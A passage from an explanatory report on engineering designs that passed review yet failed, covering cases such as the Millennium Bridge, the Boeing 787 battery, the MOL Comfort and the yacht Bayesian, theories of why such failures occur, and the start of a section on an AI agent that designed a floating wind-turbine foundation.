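Arup found this threshold in laboratory tests and in trials with people walking on the bridge. According to ENR, the sideways movement jumped at a critical loading rather than rising steadily with the size of the crowd. On the Millennium Bridge, this happened at about 160 people, far fewer than were on it on opening day. Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001) set out the research and the repair in *The London Millennium Footbridge*, a paper that other designers could use.

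The bridge's damping was only about 1 per cent of critical, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). Under the formula, raising the damping to 10 per cent with nothing else changed would raise the critical number from about 160 people to about 1,600. Arup fitted dampers, which absorb the energy of the movement, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

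Roger Ridsdill Smith, an Arup engineer who had worked on the bridge from the start, accepted that the firm was to blame but said that "nobody could have foreseen the problems". Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble* reports that he expected the British Standard to be completely rewritten. This suggests that a reviewer checking the bridge against the standard would have found nothing wrong.

His claim that nobody could have foreseen the sway is too strong. A road bridge in Auckland had swayed sideways under a crowd of marchers in 1975, and in 1993 Yozo Fujino and colleagues published measurements of people walking in time with the sway of a crowded footbridge in Japan. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (2005) notes that several other bridges had recently swayed in the same way. The evidence had been published, but a designer who relied on the code would have had no particular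 reason to look for it.

Extra scrutiny of the bridge's unusual features would probably not have helped either. Its cables were much flatter than those of an ordinary suspension bridge, but it vibrated much like other footbridges of similar span. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* reports that the movement had nothing to do with the bridge's form. Many other bridges would have swayed the same way under a similar crowd.

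#### Whether walkers must fall into step

Arup at first blamed the sway on people falling into step. Its engineers called the effect synchronous lateral excitation, and this became the standard explanation. A later study of nearly 30 bridges, reported by ENR, concluded that walking in step is a result of the instability, not its cause.

Under the derivation above, people can move a bridge without walking in step. Their ordinary footsteps push the deck at different moments and largely cancel out. But each person also adjusts their balance as the deck moves, and part of that adjustment keeps time with the deck, whatever the person's own pace. These parts add up across the crowd.

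Both explanations predict a critical number, so its existence does not settle the dispute. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* found that a model based on synchronisation closely matched the full-scale tests on the bridge. The order of events is more useful to know, and the later study concluded that the sway starts to grow before people fall into step. If so, designers cannot assume that a bridge is safe just because it sways at a rate far from normal walking pace.

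The disagreement mattered less for the repair, since dampers remove energy under either explanation. Designers of new footbridges can check for the effect in advance, and Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation* shows how, using the information from the Millennium Bridge.

### The Boeing 787 battery, 2013

The Boeing 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than older types but can overheat and catch fire. One served as the main battery, and another of the same model started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground.

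When an aircraft has a feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes extra requirements called special conditions, its main formal means of dealing with novelty. It set nine requirements for the 787's batteries, including one that the design prevent uncontrolled, self-sustaining rises in temperature or pressure. The FAA had therefore identified the general danger years before the aircraft entered service.

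Boeing had to show that the design met these conditions. In its safety assessment, it estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release hot gas and liquid, about once in 10 million flight hours. On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later, another overheated on a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Cells had vented in both batteries, though the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator.

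That is about one event in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, but the low end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is still about one in 215,000 hours, more than 40 times the prediction. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours would have been less than 1 in 70,000. Two failures were enough to disprove the estimate, but by the 3/*n* rule, confirming it would have taken 30 million hours without a failure.

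The Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The short circuit heated the cell enough to set off chemical reactions that released more heat, a process called thermal runaway. The thermal runaway then spread to the other seven cells. Boeing had not considered in its analysis that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway to spread from cell to cell.

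A single venting cell is a limited problem, but eight venting in succession can start a fire. Thermal runaway created a link between failures that an analyst might have treated as separate, just as flocks of birds can make two engines fail together in Downer's example.

Testing should have exposed the problem, but the tests were not representative. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, had not tested them under the most severe conditions possible in service. The battery it tested also differed from the final design. As with de Havilland's cabin section, engineers had a test result that seemed to rule out a failure, but the test had not properly reproduced that failure.

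Nobody has established exactly why either battery short-circuited. The NTSB visited the factory and found that welding produced loose debris and that inspections could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles inside the cells. Its tests also showed that drawing the maximum current could overheat part of a battery. The Japan Transport Safety Board investigated the second incident and reached no definite conclusion, as AIN (2014) reported. It thought cold might have contributed, because lithium metal tends to build up on a battery's electrodes at low temperatures.

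Boeing was responsible for the complete system, but it had hired the French company Thales to design this part of the electrical system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa. The FAA oversaw Boeing, Boeing oversaw Thales, and Thales oversaw GS Yuasa, but the NTSB found that none of this oversight had ensured that the factory followed normal industry practice.

In its finding of probable cause, quoted in the Aviation Safety Network's *Litium battery thermal event Incident Boeing 787-8 Dreamliner JA829J*, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to require protection against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for failing to notice this. It also found that manufacturers had too little guidance on how to justify the key assumptions in a safety assessment, a problem that came up again with the Boeing 737 MAX.

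The FAA grounded the American 787s until Boeing had changed the batteries. The new design made it harder for heat to spread between cells and put each battery in a stainless steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. Boeing could make these changes without knowing what had caused the short circuits. Like the crack arrestors on the welded ships, they were meant to limit the damage from any further failure.

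### The container ship MOL Comfort, 2013

On 17 June 2013 the hull of the MOL Comfort, a ship that could carry about 8,000 standard containers, fractured in the middle of the Indian Ocean. The ship broke in two, and both halves later sank. gCaptain's *ClassNK Completes Forensic Study of MOL Comfort Structural Failure* describes this as the worst loss of a container ship in history. ClassNK, a Japanese classification society, had certified the ship.

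Like the wartime ships, the MOL Comfort broke while hogging. The wartime ships cracked across the deck, whereas the MOL Comfort's bottom plates buckled under the compression that hogging causes. A committee of the Japanese transport ministry, MLIT, concluded that the fracture had begun in the bottom plates under the No. 6 cargo hold and spread up the side of the ship.

The bottom plates carried a second load as well. Large container ships have a double bottom, with an outer shell and an inner floor. Water presses up on the shell, and if the cargo above is not heavy enough to balance this pressure, the double bottom bows upwards between the walls of the hold. This also compresses the outer plates. The total compression in a plate is therefore roughly

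σ = *M*/*Z* + σ_L

Here *M* is the bending moment on the whole hull, and *Z* measures how well the hull's cross-section resists bending. The term σ_L is the extra compression from the lateral load, which acts at right angles to the plates. A ship can have an acceptable *M*/*Z* and still fail because σ_L is too large.

The rules covered the hull's vertical bending but did not properly combine it with the lateral load. Seatrade Maritime reports that the MOL Comfort performed as well as similar ships against the vertical bending standard of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). When ClassNK included lateral loads, the ship did significantly worse than the others.

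Inspectors found buckles in the bottom plates of the sister ships, some about 20 millimetres high. The MOL Comfort's maintenance records also showed buckling under the No. 5 hold, just forward of where the fracture probably began. Such buckles had not sunk a ship, so it would have been easy to treat them as a repair problem rather than as evidence of weakness, as shipowners had done with cracks in riveted liners.

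ClassNK's panel found no earlier case of a collapse like the MOL Comfort's, according to SAFETY4SEA's *ClassNK publishes report on MOL COMFORT Incident*. The calculated load exceeded the hull's strength only if the panel allowed for uncertainties, such as waves worse than estimated, weaker steel or containers heavier than declared. Even then, the overlap between load and strength was "very narrow", as quoted in FreightWaves' *ClassNK releases report on MOL Comfort accident*.

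Another classification society, DNV GL, disagreed with the official account and blamed a "non-robust" design, according to Maritime Cyprus. ClassNK's own results partly support this view, because other ships withstood the same combination of loads better. The buckling in sister ships also makes it harder to blame the loss on an unlucky combination of bad weather and heavy containers. But a 20-millimetre dent is much less severe than a broken hull, so the buckling does not prove that the design would have failed without the other factors.

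Engineers understood both loads separately and could calculate their combined effect with computer models. But they had never seen the combination break a ship, and the common rules did not require this calculation. The operator strengthened the sister ships. In 2015 IACS adopted new requirements for container ships that reduce the hull's calculated strength in hogging to allow for the bending of the double bottom.

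### The yacht Bayesian, 2024

The Bayesian was a 56-metre British sailing yacht with a 72-metre mast. Before dawn on 19 August 2024, it was anchored off Sicily with its sails down when a violent thunderstorm hit. The wind pushed it onto its side in less than 15 seconds, and it flooded and sank. Seven of the 22 people on board died.

The approved stability documents for the sailing yacht Bayesian left out the motoring condition, with no sails set and the centreboard, a movable keel that adds stability when lowered, raised. The yacht was vulnerable to severe winds in this condition, and the documents did not identify the risk, according to the final report of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the sailing yacht Bayesian* (2026).

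A UK government service had approved the stability booklet in 2008, under a code for large yachts. According to the MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation into the foundering of the yacht Bayesian* (2025), the booklet gave stability curves for the yacht under sail at three weights, always with the centreboard lowered. In these conditions the yacht could lean to between 84 and 92 degrees before it lost the ability to right itself. The interim report put the limit at only 70.6 degrees with the centreboard raised and little fuel and water on board. SuperyachtNews' *Bayesian crew officially exonerated*, a crew association's summary of the final report, gives a revised figure of 73 degrees.

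This condition was easy to overlook because sailors take in sail to protect a yacht from strong wind. But the Bayesian's mast was so large that, in a wind from the side, it produced more than half of the total force tipping the yacht. According to the interim calculations, a gust of 63.4 knots from the side would probably capsize the yacht. The final report estimated that the wind reached at least 68 knots.

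The crew could have lowered the centreboard at anchor, but this made the yacht swing about and pull harder on its anchor. They usually left it up to avoid dragging the anchor. Nobody had told them that the yacht was easier to knock over with the board up.

According to *Bayesian Disaster Prompts Calls for Overhaul of Superyacht Safety Standards* (Schuler, 2026), neither the code used in 2008 nor its successor required certain large sailing yachts to show how they would withstand strong wind with the sails down. The MAIB has recommended a study of similar yachts, followed by changes to the code. It also found an error in the original approval, because the yacht would start to flood at a smaller angle of heel than the code allowed, but concluded that this error did not directly contribute to the sinking.

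According to Yachting World's *Why did the Bayesian sink?*, Italian prosecutors blame the crew instead and described the winds as little more than a squall. They had charged no one by the time of the final report in November 2026. The crew association says the MAIB cleared the crew, but the MAIB does not investigate to assign blame. The approved documents did not warn the crew about the condition the yacht was in.

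### How the cases compare

None of the eight cases clearly involved a previously unknown failure mechanism. The MOL Comfort comes closest, because investigators found no earlier ship that had collapsed in the same way. The failures may look more foreseeable than they were, because investigators search hard for precedents after an accident.

The table assigns each case to one or two of the four situations: nobody knew the mechanism, people outside the review knew it, reviewers judged it too unlikely or too weak to matter, or the test was unrepresentative. For the MOL Comfort and the Bayesian, "test" means calculations that covered only some of the loads or conditions in service.

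| Case | What the review covered | What it missed | Situation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge | Traffic and steady wind | Torsional flutter | Others knew the mechanism, though not for a deck of this shape |
| Welded ships | Hull bending and the strength of smooth steel bars | Brittle fracture from notches in the cold | Others knew parts of the mechanism; unrepresentative test |
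| Comet | Proof tests, then fatigue in an overloaded cabin section | Early fatigue at the edges of windows | Unrepresentative test; after Elba, also judged too unlikely |
| Electra | Flutter with sound engine mounts | Propeller whirl with a weakened mount | Others knew the mechanism |
| Millennium Bridge | The existing British Standard | Negative damping from walkers | Others knew the mechanism |
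| Boeing 787 battery | Nine special conditions and a predicted venting rate | A short circuit spreading from cell to cell | Unrepresentative test; also judged too unlikely |
| MOL Comfort | Vertical bending of the hull | Buckling under combined vertical and lateral loads | Closest to nobody knew; also an unrepresentative calculation |
| Bayesian | Stability under sail with the centreboard lowered | Knockdown with no sails set and the centreboard raised | Unrepresentative calculation |

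## What engineers and sociologists concluded from these failures

Engineers looking for a common cause of these failures have mostly studied how a type of design changes over decades. Sociologists have studied how organisations treat warnings and how far tests can establish that a machine is safe. Their explanations overlap, but each fits some cases much better than others.

### Successful designs stretched too far

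In 1977 Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, Alastair Walker, published a study of large metal bridges that had collapsed. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, summarises it in American Scientist (2004). Sibly and Walker thought the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required, but had unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". Over years of success, engineers had forgotten the assumptions behind their methods, so they no longer knew when the methods stopped being valid.

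The idea that a design can fail when scaled up goes back at least to Galileo. An article from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006) mentions his stories of large ships and obelisks that broke up although their builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the cross-section, so the stress from its own weight doubles.

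The same reasoning applies to any effect that designers leave out. Suppose the load they calculate grows with the span *L* as *L*^*m*, and the effect they ignore grows as *L*^*n*. The ratio of the ignored effect to the calculated load then grows as *L*^(*n* − *m*). If *n* − *m* is 2, an effect that is 2 per cent of the calculated load on an early bridge is 8 per cent at twice the span and 32 per cent at four times. Engineers could ignore it safely for decades, and each successful bridge would make it seem less important.

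Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee, which fell in 1847, is a good example. Foundries seldom cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans engineers joined beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties. The Dee Bridge was the longest of this type, at almost 100 feet. The government inspector who passed it disliked the design. According to the historian James Sutherland, the inspector virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

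The Tay Bridge in Scotland is a weaker example of a good method taken too far, because it seems to have been simply a poor bridge. It fell in a storm in 1879 with a train carrying 75 passengers. None of its spans was longer than engineers were used to, but its designer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely a fifth of what the bridge may have faced that night. The president of the court of inquiry called it "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained".

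The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907 and killed 75 workers. Its planned 1,800-foot main span would have been the longest of its kind, but only by about 100 feet. A royal commission found that the project was badly organised. The chief consultant never visited the site. The main designer did visit but had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs.

Among the later cases, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the best example of a stretched design. The Electra also fits well, because propeller whirl became dangerous only once engines and propellers were large. The Liberty ships were not enlarged versions of an earlier design. Their builders replaced riveted joints with welded ones and so lost the seams that had stopped cracks from spreading, a protection nobody had designed. The 787's battery was a new technology, which Sibly and Walker's account of ageing methods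 does not cover.

Based on their explanation, reviewers of any enlarged design can usefully ask which effects the old method left out because they were once too small to matter. To answer, someone still has to think of the right effect.

### A collapse every 30 years

Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses had come at roughly equal intervals. Two steel box-girder bridges that fell during construction in 1970 seemed to continue the pattern.

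| Bridge | Year of collapse | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | – |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | 33 |
| Cleddau (Milford Haven), Wales, and West Gate, Australia | 1970 | 30 |

The dates are surprisingly regular if these were the only collapses that could have counted. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random in the 123 years between them, the chance that every gap is at least 28 years is (1 − 4 × 28/123)³, or about 1 in 1,400.

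But other collapses could have been chosen. If 20 serious collapses had happened at random times in the same period, there would be 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and on average about 0.8 of those sets would be spaced this regularly by chance. Sibly chose bridges whose designers had extended existing methods, so he probably did not select them for their dates. Still, a different analyst could have included the Wheeling bridge, which fell in 1854, or the welded bridge at Hasselt, which fell in 1938.

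Sibly and Walker accepted that the 30-year interval between failures might be a coincidence, but they also suggested that one generation of engineers might fail to pass on what it knew to the next. Brady was still asking whether it was more than a coincidence 35 years later, in *The 30-year failure cycle*. Tacoma is weak evidence for a gap between generations, because Moisseiff, who designed the bridge in 1938, had also worked on the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909, and the profession had begun to forget what it knew before his career started.

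Petroski used the pattern to predict that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose cables run straight from the towers to the deck, would fail catastrophically around 2000, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*. By 2004 no completed bridge of this type had done so, although many had needed dampers to control vibrating cables. Petroski argued that footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead, because the London Millennium Bridge and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris had both swayed badly when they opened. Discover later suggested that a collapse in 2007 might be the failure Petroski had predicted.

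A forecast is very hard to disprove if it can be satisfied by a different kind of bridge, a bridge that did not fall, or a collapse seven years late. Petroski expects the next test around 2030. The Paris bridge is more useful as an example of an unrepresentative test. Before it opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal troublesome vibrations, but it still swayed so much on its first day that the authorities closed it.

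### Warnings that did not change the decision

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought the problem lay more in organisations than in engineering methods. According to *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010), Turner studied a series of accidents in the 1970s and found that people had overlooked or ignored warnings before each one. He called such accidents failures of foresight, and published his book *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. He did not think the warnings were easy to act on, but if they existed, someone could in principle have prevented the accident.

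Later researchers examined why organisations ignore warnings. In a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's engineers gradually came to accept abnormal behaviour in the seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

*Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) draws on similar studies of Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it during launch. The engineers most worried about the foam struggled to make the mission's managers listen, and the managers classed the damage as a repair to make after landing. NASA was then trying to meet 211 performance targets and had publicly promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004.

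The Boeing 737 MAX is a clearer example for design review. It was a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s, with larger engines mounted further forward. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

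People at Boeing had already considered this kind of failure. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Before that, a company test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the simulator result.

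Boeing had reproduced the MAX's dangerous behaviour in a simulator before the aircraft entered service, and engineers already understood that a sensor can fail, so the crashes did not involve an unmodelled mechanism. At Tacoma, by contrast, no reviewer had a calculation or a test showing that the deck would twist. Downer argues that some accidents are unavoidable, but in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* he attributes the MAX crashes to "avoidable design shortcomings".

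Turner's explanation also fits parts of the older cases. The state's own engineers and Condron objected to Moisseiff's bridge, though they may not have known the mechanism by which it would fail. Owners of the MOL Comfort's sister ships could see buckled plates on their own vessels.

How much a warning tells a manager also depends on how often people object to designs that turn out to be safe. Suppose one novel design in 1,000 has a fatal flaw, and engineers object to every flawed design and to 5 per cent of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 designs, they would object to about 51, only one of which would fail. An investigator who starts from that failure finds a clear warning that somebody ignored, but the manager who received it had no easy way to tell it from the other 50.

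A specific warning is much more useful than a general one. Engineers can answer a question about one sensor by finding out what happens when that sensor fails. The 737 MAX supports Turner's view better than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge does because the warning identified the failure and a test had shown its effect.

### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

John Downer thinks Turner's explanation leaves out an important group of accidents, which he calls "epistemic accidents" or "rational accidents". These happen because engineers hold a false belief about a technology for good reasons.

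His argument builds on the problem of relevance. Engineers have to make assumptions about what a test must reproduce. If one of these assumptions is false, the design and its test can contain the same mistake. No procedure can guarantee that engineers will find every such mistake before service, so some will cause accidents.

Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, gives the Fukushima nuclear plant as a partial example. The designers based its flood defences on an estimate of the largest earthquake likely off the coast. The regulators assessed those defences using models that relied on the same estimate, so their check could not reveal that the estimate was too low. Downer acknowledges that seismologists had learned more by the time of the accident, so the plant's owners might have had reason to rebuild the defences.

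He also disagrees with Vaughan about Challenger. The behaviour of a complex machine rarely matches its engineers' predictions exactly, and most of the differences are harmless. In his view, NASA's engineers may have had no clear way to recognise the dangerous difference before the accident.

Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents from what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several small faults combine in a way that nobody could have predicted. Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979 after a series of valve and indicator problems. Engineers already knew that valves stick and indicator lights fail, so they learned little about either from the accident, and the same combination is unlikely to happen again.

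An epistemic accident is likely to be repeated until engineers correct the false belief behind it, because every copy of the design has the same flaw. It is also more likely in an innovative design, because engineers have less experience that could correct their beliefs. Several of the cases fit this description. Two Comets probably broke up for the same reason, two Electras lost wings, and two 787 batteries overheated within nine days. But repetition alone does not identify an epistemic accident, since the 737 MAX also crashed twice from one flaw, which Downer considers avoidable.

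### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 left Hilo for a short flight between Hawaiian islands. At 24,000 feet, 18 feet of the cabin's upper skin tore away, leaving passengers strapped into their seats in the open air. The pilots landed on Maui. One flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

Boeing had designed the cabin to survive a tear. Metal straps divided its skin into panels ten inches square. A crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that the skin would flap open around one panel and let the air out safely. The cabin was also designed to tolerate worse damage, up to a crack 40 inches long across two panels.

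Boeing also tested the 737's design. Engineers expected the largest tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of cabin. The skin flapped open as intended. They pressurised a separate half-fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they planned for in service, and found no major cracks. The test met the FAA's requirements. When some 737s approached their planned life, Boeing acquired and tested an old airframe, which also performed as expected.

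The aircraft that failed differed from the test specimens in several ways. Boeing had joined the skin sheets of its early 737s with glue as well as rivets. The glue came on a tape that workers had to keep cold until they used it. Moisture condensed on the tape if it was too cold, and the glue began to set if it warmed too soon. Either could weaken the bond. On Flight 243's aircraft, built in 1969, salt water had seeped between poorly bonded sheets. Corrosion forced the sheets apart and put extra load on the rivets, and small fatigue cracks grew from the rivet holes.

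Engineers knew that such cracks could form at many holes at once, but they believed that none could grow from undetectable to 40 inches long between inspections. However, short cracks could join into a long one. If rivets are spaced an inch apart and a crack just under half an inch long extends from each side of every hole, tearing the metal between the cracks along a row of 40 rivets creates a single crack about 40 inches long. On Flight 243, the cracks joined along a row of rivets and made a tear too long for the straps to control.

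One objection is that the aviation industry had known for years that bonding faults in some early 737s caused the skin to crack. The NTSB called Aloha's maintenance programme deficient, though the airline replied that it had complied with all the FAA's requirements. On this reading, the accident was what Turner called a failure of foresight, because a known defect went uncorrected.

Downer answers that engineers knew about the fault but had good reason to think it manageable. They expected cracks to grow slowly, inspectors to find them, and the straps to contain any that inspectors missed. They could not infer that these protections could fail together just from knowing that the glue could fail.

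This explains well why experts were not more worried, but it does not rule out that an available test could have corrected them. Once engineers knew that some joints were badly bonded, they could have tested a cabin with such joints, preferably an old one from a salty climate. The test would have been expensive, and they might still have missed the right combination of age, corrosion and loading. Boeing did test an old airframe, but it was properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. Choosing that specimen was a judgment, much like de Havilland's decision to reuse its strengthened cabin section.

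The right test was possible for both the Comet and the Tacoma bridge, but nobody had a strong enough reason to choose it. The Court blamed nobody for trusting the Comet's cabin, although a fatigue test on an unused one would probably have exposed the flaw. A wind tunnel test of the deck could have done the same at Tacoma.

Downer uses the Aloha accident mainly to illustrate his argument that epistemic accidents must exist if some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain. The argument seems correct, but it does not show how common such accidents are. He offers no rule for identifying them and accepts that most accidents may have organisational causes. He also recognises that a company could call its own negligence an epistemic accident to avoid blame.

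### How airliners became reliable anyway

Airliners crash less often than one would expect if tests always leave some doubt about their safety. Downer thinks that changing designs slowly helps engineers make a new airliner safe, as well as helping regulators judge it. Rare failures that no test reproduced appear in service, investigators find their causes, and engineers correct the next version.

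These lessons are usually narrow. A discovery about cracks around one arrangement of rivets may be useless for an aircraft made from a different material, so Downer thinks manufacturers must keep most of the design the same to benefit from what they learn. Boeing collects lessons from service in an internal book called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when planning new airliners. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was a process of fifty, sixty or seventy years.

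Keeping a design unchanged makes it more predictable but does not by itself make it safe. If no one learned from failures, a regulator could correctly predict that a mediocre design would remain mediocre.

Keeping a design stable also means that manufacturers delay or reject changes that might make aircraft cheaper, faster or cleaner. It does not prevent every mistake, either. The 737 MAX was a modified version of one of the airliners with the most service experience in the world. Regulators scrutinize a light modification less than a new design, and Downer points out that they cannot define precisely what counts as light.

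### What surveys measure about review

Surveys of ordinary structural failures come closer than the famous cases to showing how often reviewers catch errors. One of the largest, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, by the engineers Matousek and Schneider (1976), examined some 800 failures. *Lessons From European Failures* (Hauser, 1979) reviewed an investigation of about 800 European failures, probably the same one. The investigation found that few structures fail in use, and that those failures came mostly from the natural environment and from mistakes in planning or construction.

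Fraczek's (1979) North American survey, *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors*, collected reports of 275 errors in concrete structures from consulting engineers and government agencies. In about three-quarters of the cases, the first sign of the error was damage to the structure, with 39 collapses and 172 cases of cracking, leaking, settling or similar trouble. The other 64 errors were found in other ways.

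Review may catch much more than a quarter of errors. When a checker finds a mistake on a drawing, the designer corrects it, and usually nobody has a reason to report it to a survey years later. To measure the true share, researchers would need to count the errors that reviewers corrected as well as those they missed, or plant known errors in designs and see how many the reviewers found.

More checking of the same kind may not help much with the errors that remain. Joachim Scheer, an engineer who compiled a book on bridge failures, found "hardly any case which could have been prevented by more detailed calculation" (quoted by the blogger Happy Pontist, 2010, in *Failed Bridges*). He attributed failures to possibilities that nobody had included in the calculation, or to what looks in hindsight like gross rashness. This is an experienced engineer's judgment rather than a count, but it is consistent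 with Tacoma, where a complete check of the stresses would probably have supported approval.

### The novel designs that worked

Even a perfect survey of failures could not show how risky novelty is, because it would leave out the novel designs that succeeded. Five collapses would be a failure rate of 10 per cent among 50 unusual bridges, but only 0.1 per cent among 5,000. Engineers have studied the collapses closely, but there is no agreed list of the unusual bridges that stayed up, or even an agreed definition of "unusual". The Forth Bridge of 1890, for instance, used a form that was relatively unfamiliar at that scale, and engineers around the world copied it.

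Concorde is one of the few novel designs with a known number of flights, and it crashed once in about 50,000. Downer considers this rate an order of magnitude worse than that of conventional airliners, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million.

Downer also cites an estimate that a person would have to take a random airline flight every day for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, which is a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. The Concorde crash killed everyone aboard, so the figures are roughly comparable, and even the lowest risk in Concorde's interval is about five times higher. The record therefore supports Downer's view that Concorde was less safe, but it is too limited to show precisely how much less, and it is not reliable evidence about novel aircraft in general.

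Counting only collapses can also make novelty look safer than it is, because a design with a serious flaw may never meet the conditions that would expose it. The wind tunnel model of the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly unstable in twist, but the bridge is still standing and would be counted as a success.

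## AI-generated engineering designs and the checks they pass

People produced all the designs discussed so far. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system designed the floating foundation of a very large wind turbine, and that a classification society approved the concept. Nobody has built the foundation yet. Like the Tacoma Narrows Bridge before construction, it is a novel structure that has passed a review but has no service record.

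### Language models and optimisation software

People use "AI design" for two kinds of software, the older of which is optimisation software. An engineer specifies the available space, the loads, the goal and the limits, and the software searches for the best shape or dimensions. In topology optimisation, for example, the software divides a block of material into small elements, calculates how much load each one carries, and removes those that carry little.

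A large language model works mainly from text. An agent is a language model that plans a task in steps and runs other programs to carry them out. *Workshop Summary Report* (Crill and Siegler, 2025), which covers a NASA workshop on new technology for space missions, lists agents separately from generative design, which proposes shapes, and surrogate models, which quickly approximate detailed simulations. For a space telescope, generative design might propose hundreds of lightweight frames, and a surrogate model might pick out the most stable. An agent would manage the process by passing each task to the right tool.

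An optimiser's mistakes come mostly from the loads and limits that people gave it. An agent can also misread a requirement, choose an unsuitable tool or set one up badly. When it uses ordinary engineering programs for the physics, as the agent that designed the foundation did, its calculations omit whatever those programs omit.

### How the agent designed the foundation

The foundation is a semi-submersible, a group of floating steel columns joined by braces and moored to the seabed. It has to support a 20-megawatt (MW) turbine. The agent began with written requirements, including the owner's intentions, the sea conditions at the site and the classification society's rules, and turned them into a structured specification. It took its basic layout from an existing reference platform and ran a topology optimisation to minimise

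*C* = ½*U*ᵀ*KU*

where *U* lists how far each point of the structure moves under load and *K* describes its stiffness. For a fixed amount of steel, a lower *C* means a stiffer structure. The program moved material from lightly stressed regions to highly stressed ones until *C* almost stopped changing. This can also remove unintended protection, if the material had been guarding against a load that nobody listed.

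The agent then enlarged the platform. It kept the vertical dimensions and multiplied the horizontal ones by

*s* = *x*√(*P*₂/*P*₁)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the old and new power ratings, and *x* is a correction that a further optimisation finds. Going from 5 MW to 20 MW, for instance, would double the width before the correction. Sibly and Walker's study of bridges suggests looking hardest at this step, because an effect that was negligible on the smaller platform may matter on the larger one. The later simulations would reveal such an effect only if they modelled it.

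Next, the agent used particle swarm optimisation to set the diameter and thickness of each steel tube. In this method, many trial designs move through the range of possible dimensions, each drawn towards the best ones found so far. The agent was looking for the lightest design within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Average tilt in operation | 5° | Turbine leaning too far |
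| Maximum tilt in operation | 10° | Turbine leaning too far |
| Calculated load on a part, as a share of its allowed strength | 1.0 | Overloaded steel |
| Natural frequency | Away from the rotor's turning rate and three times that rate | Resonance with the rotor and its three blades |
| Fatigue damage over 25 years | One-third of the amount that causes failure | Fatigue at critical welded joints |

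Running a full simulation for every trial design would have taken too long, so the sizing step estimated stresses and movements from a simpler static analysis. A program called Zwind then simulated the wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls together, in normal power production and in an extreme sea state.

If a calculation failed or a result broke a limit, the agent chose from a fixed set of corrections and tried again. If a part was overloaded, it changed the dimensions. If a calculation did not converge on an answer, it accepted a less exact one or applied the load in smaller steps. Engineers often do the same, but a calculation can also fail to converge because the structure is buckling, and accepting a less exact answer could then hide the buckling. The system logs every step, so a reviewer can look for such cases.

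### A saving of 8.1 per cent

Yu and colleagues compared the AI-generated foundation with TuQiang, a 20 MW floating turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers spent two years developing. The AI-generated foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1 per cent less than TuQiang's 278. For 20 MW, the totals are 5,110 and 5,560 tonnes.

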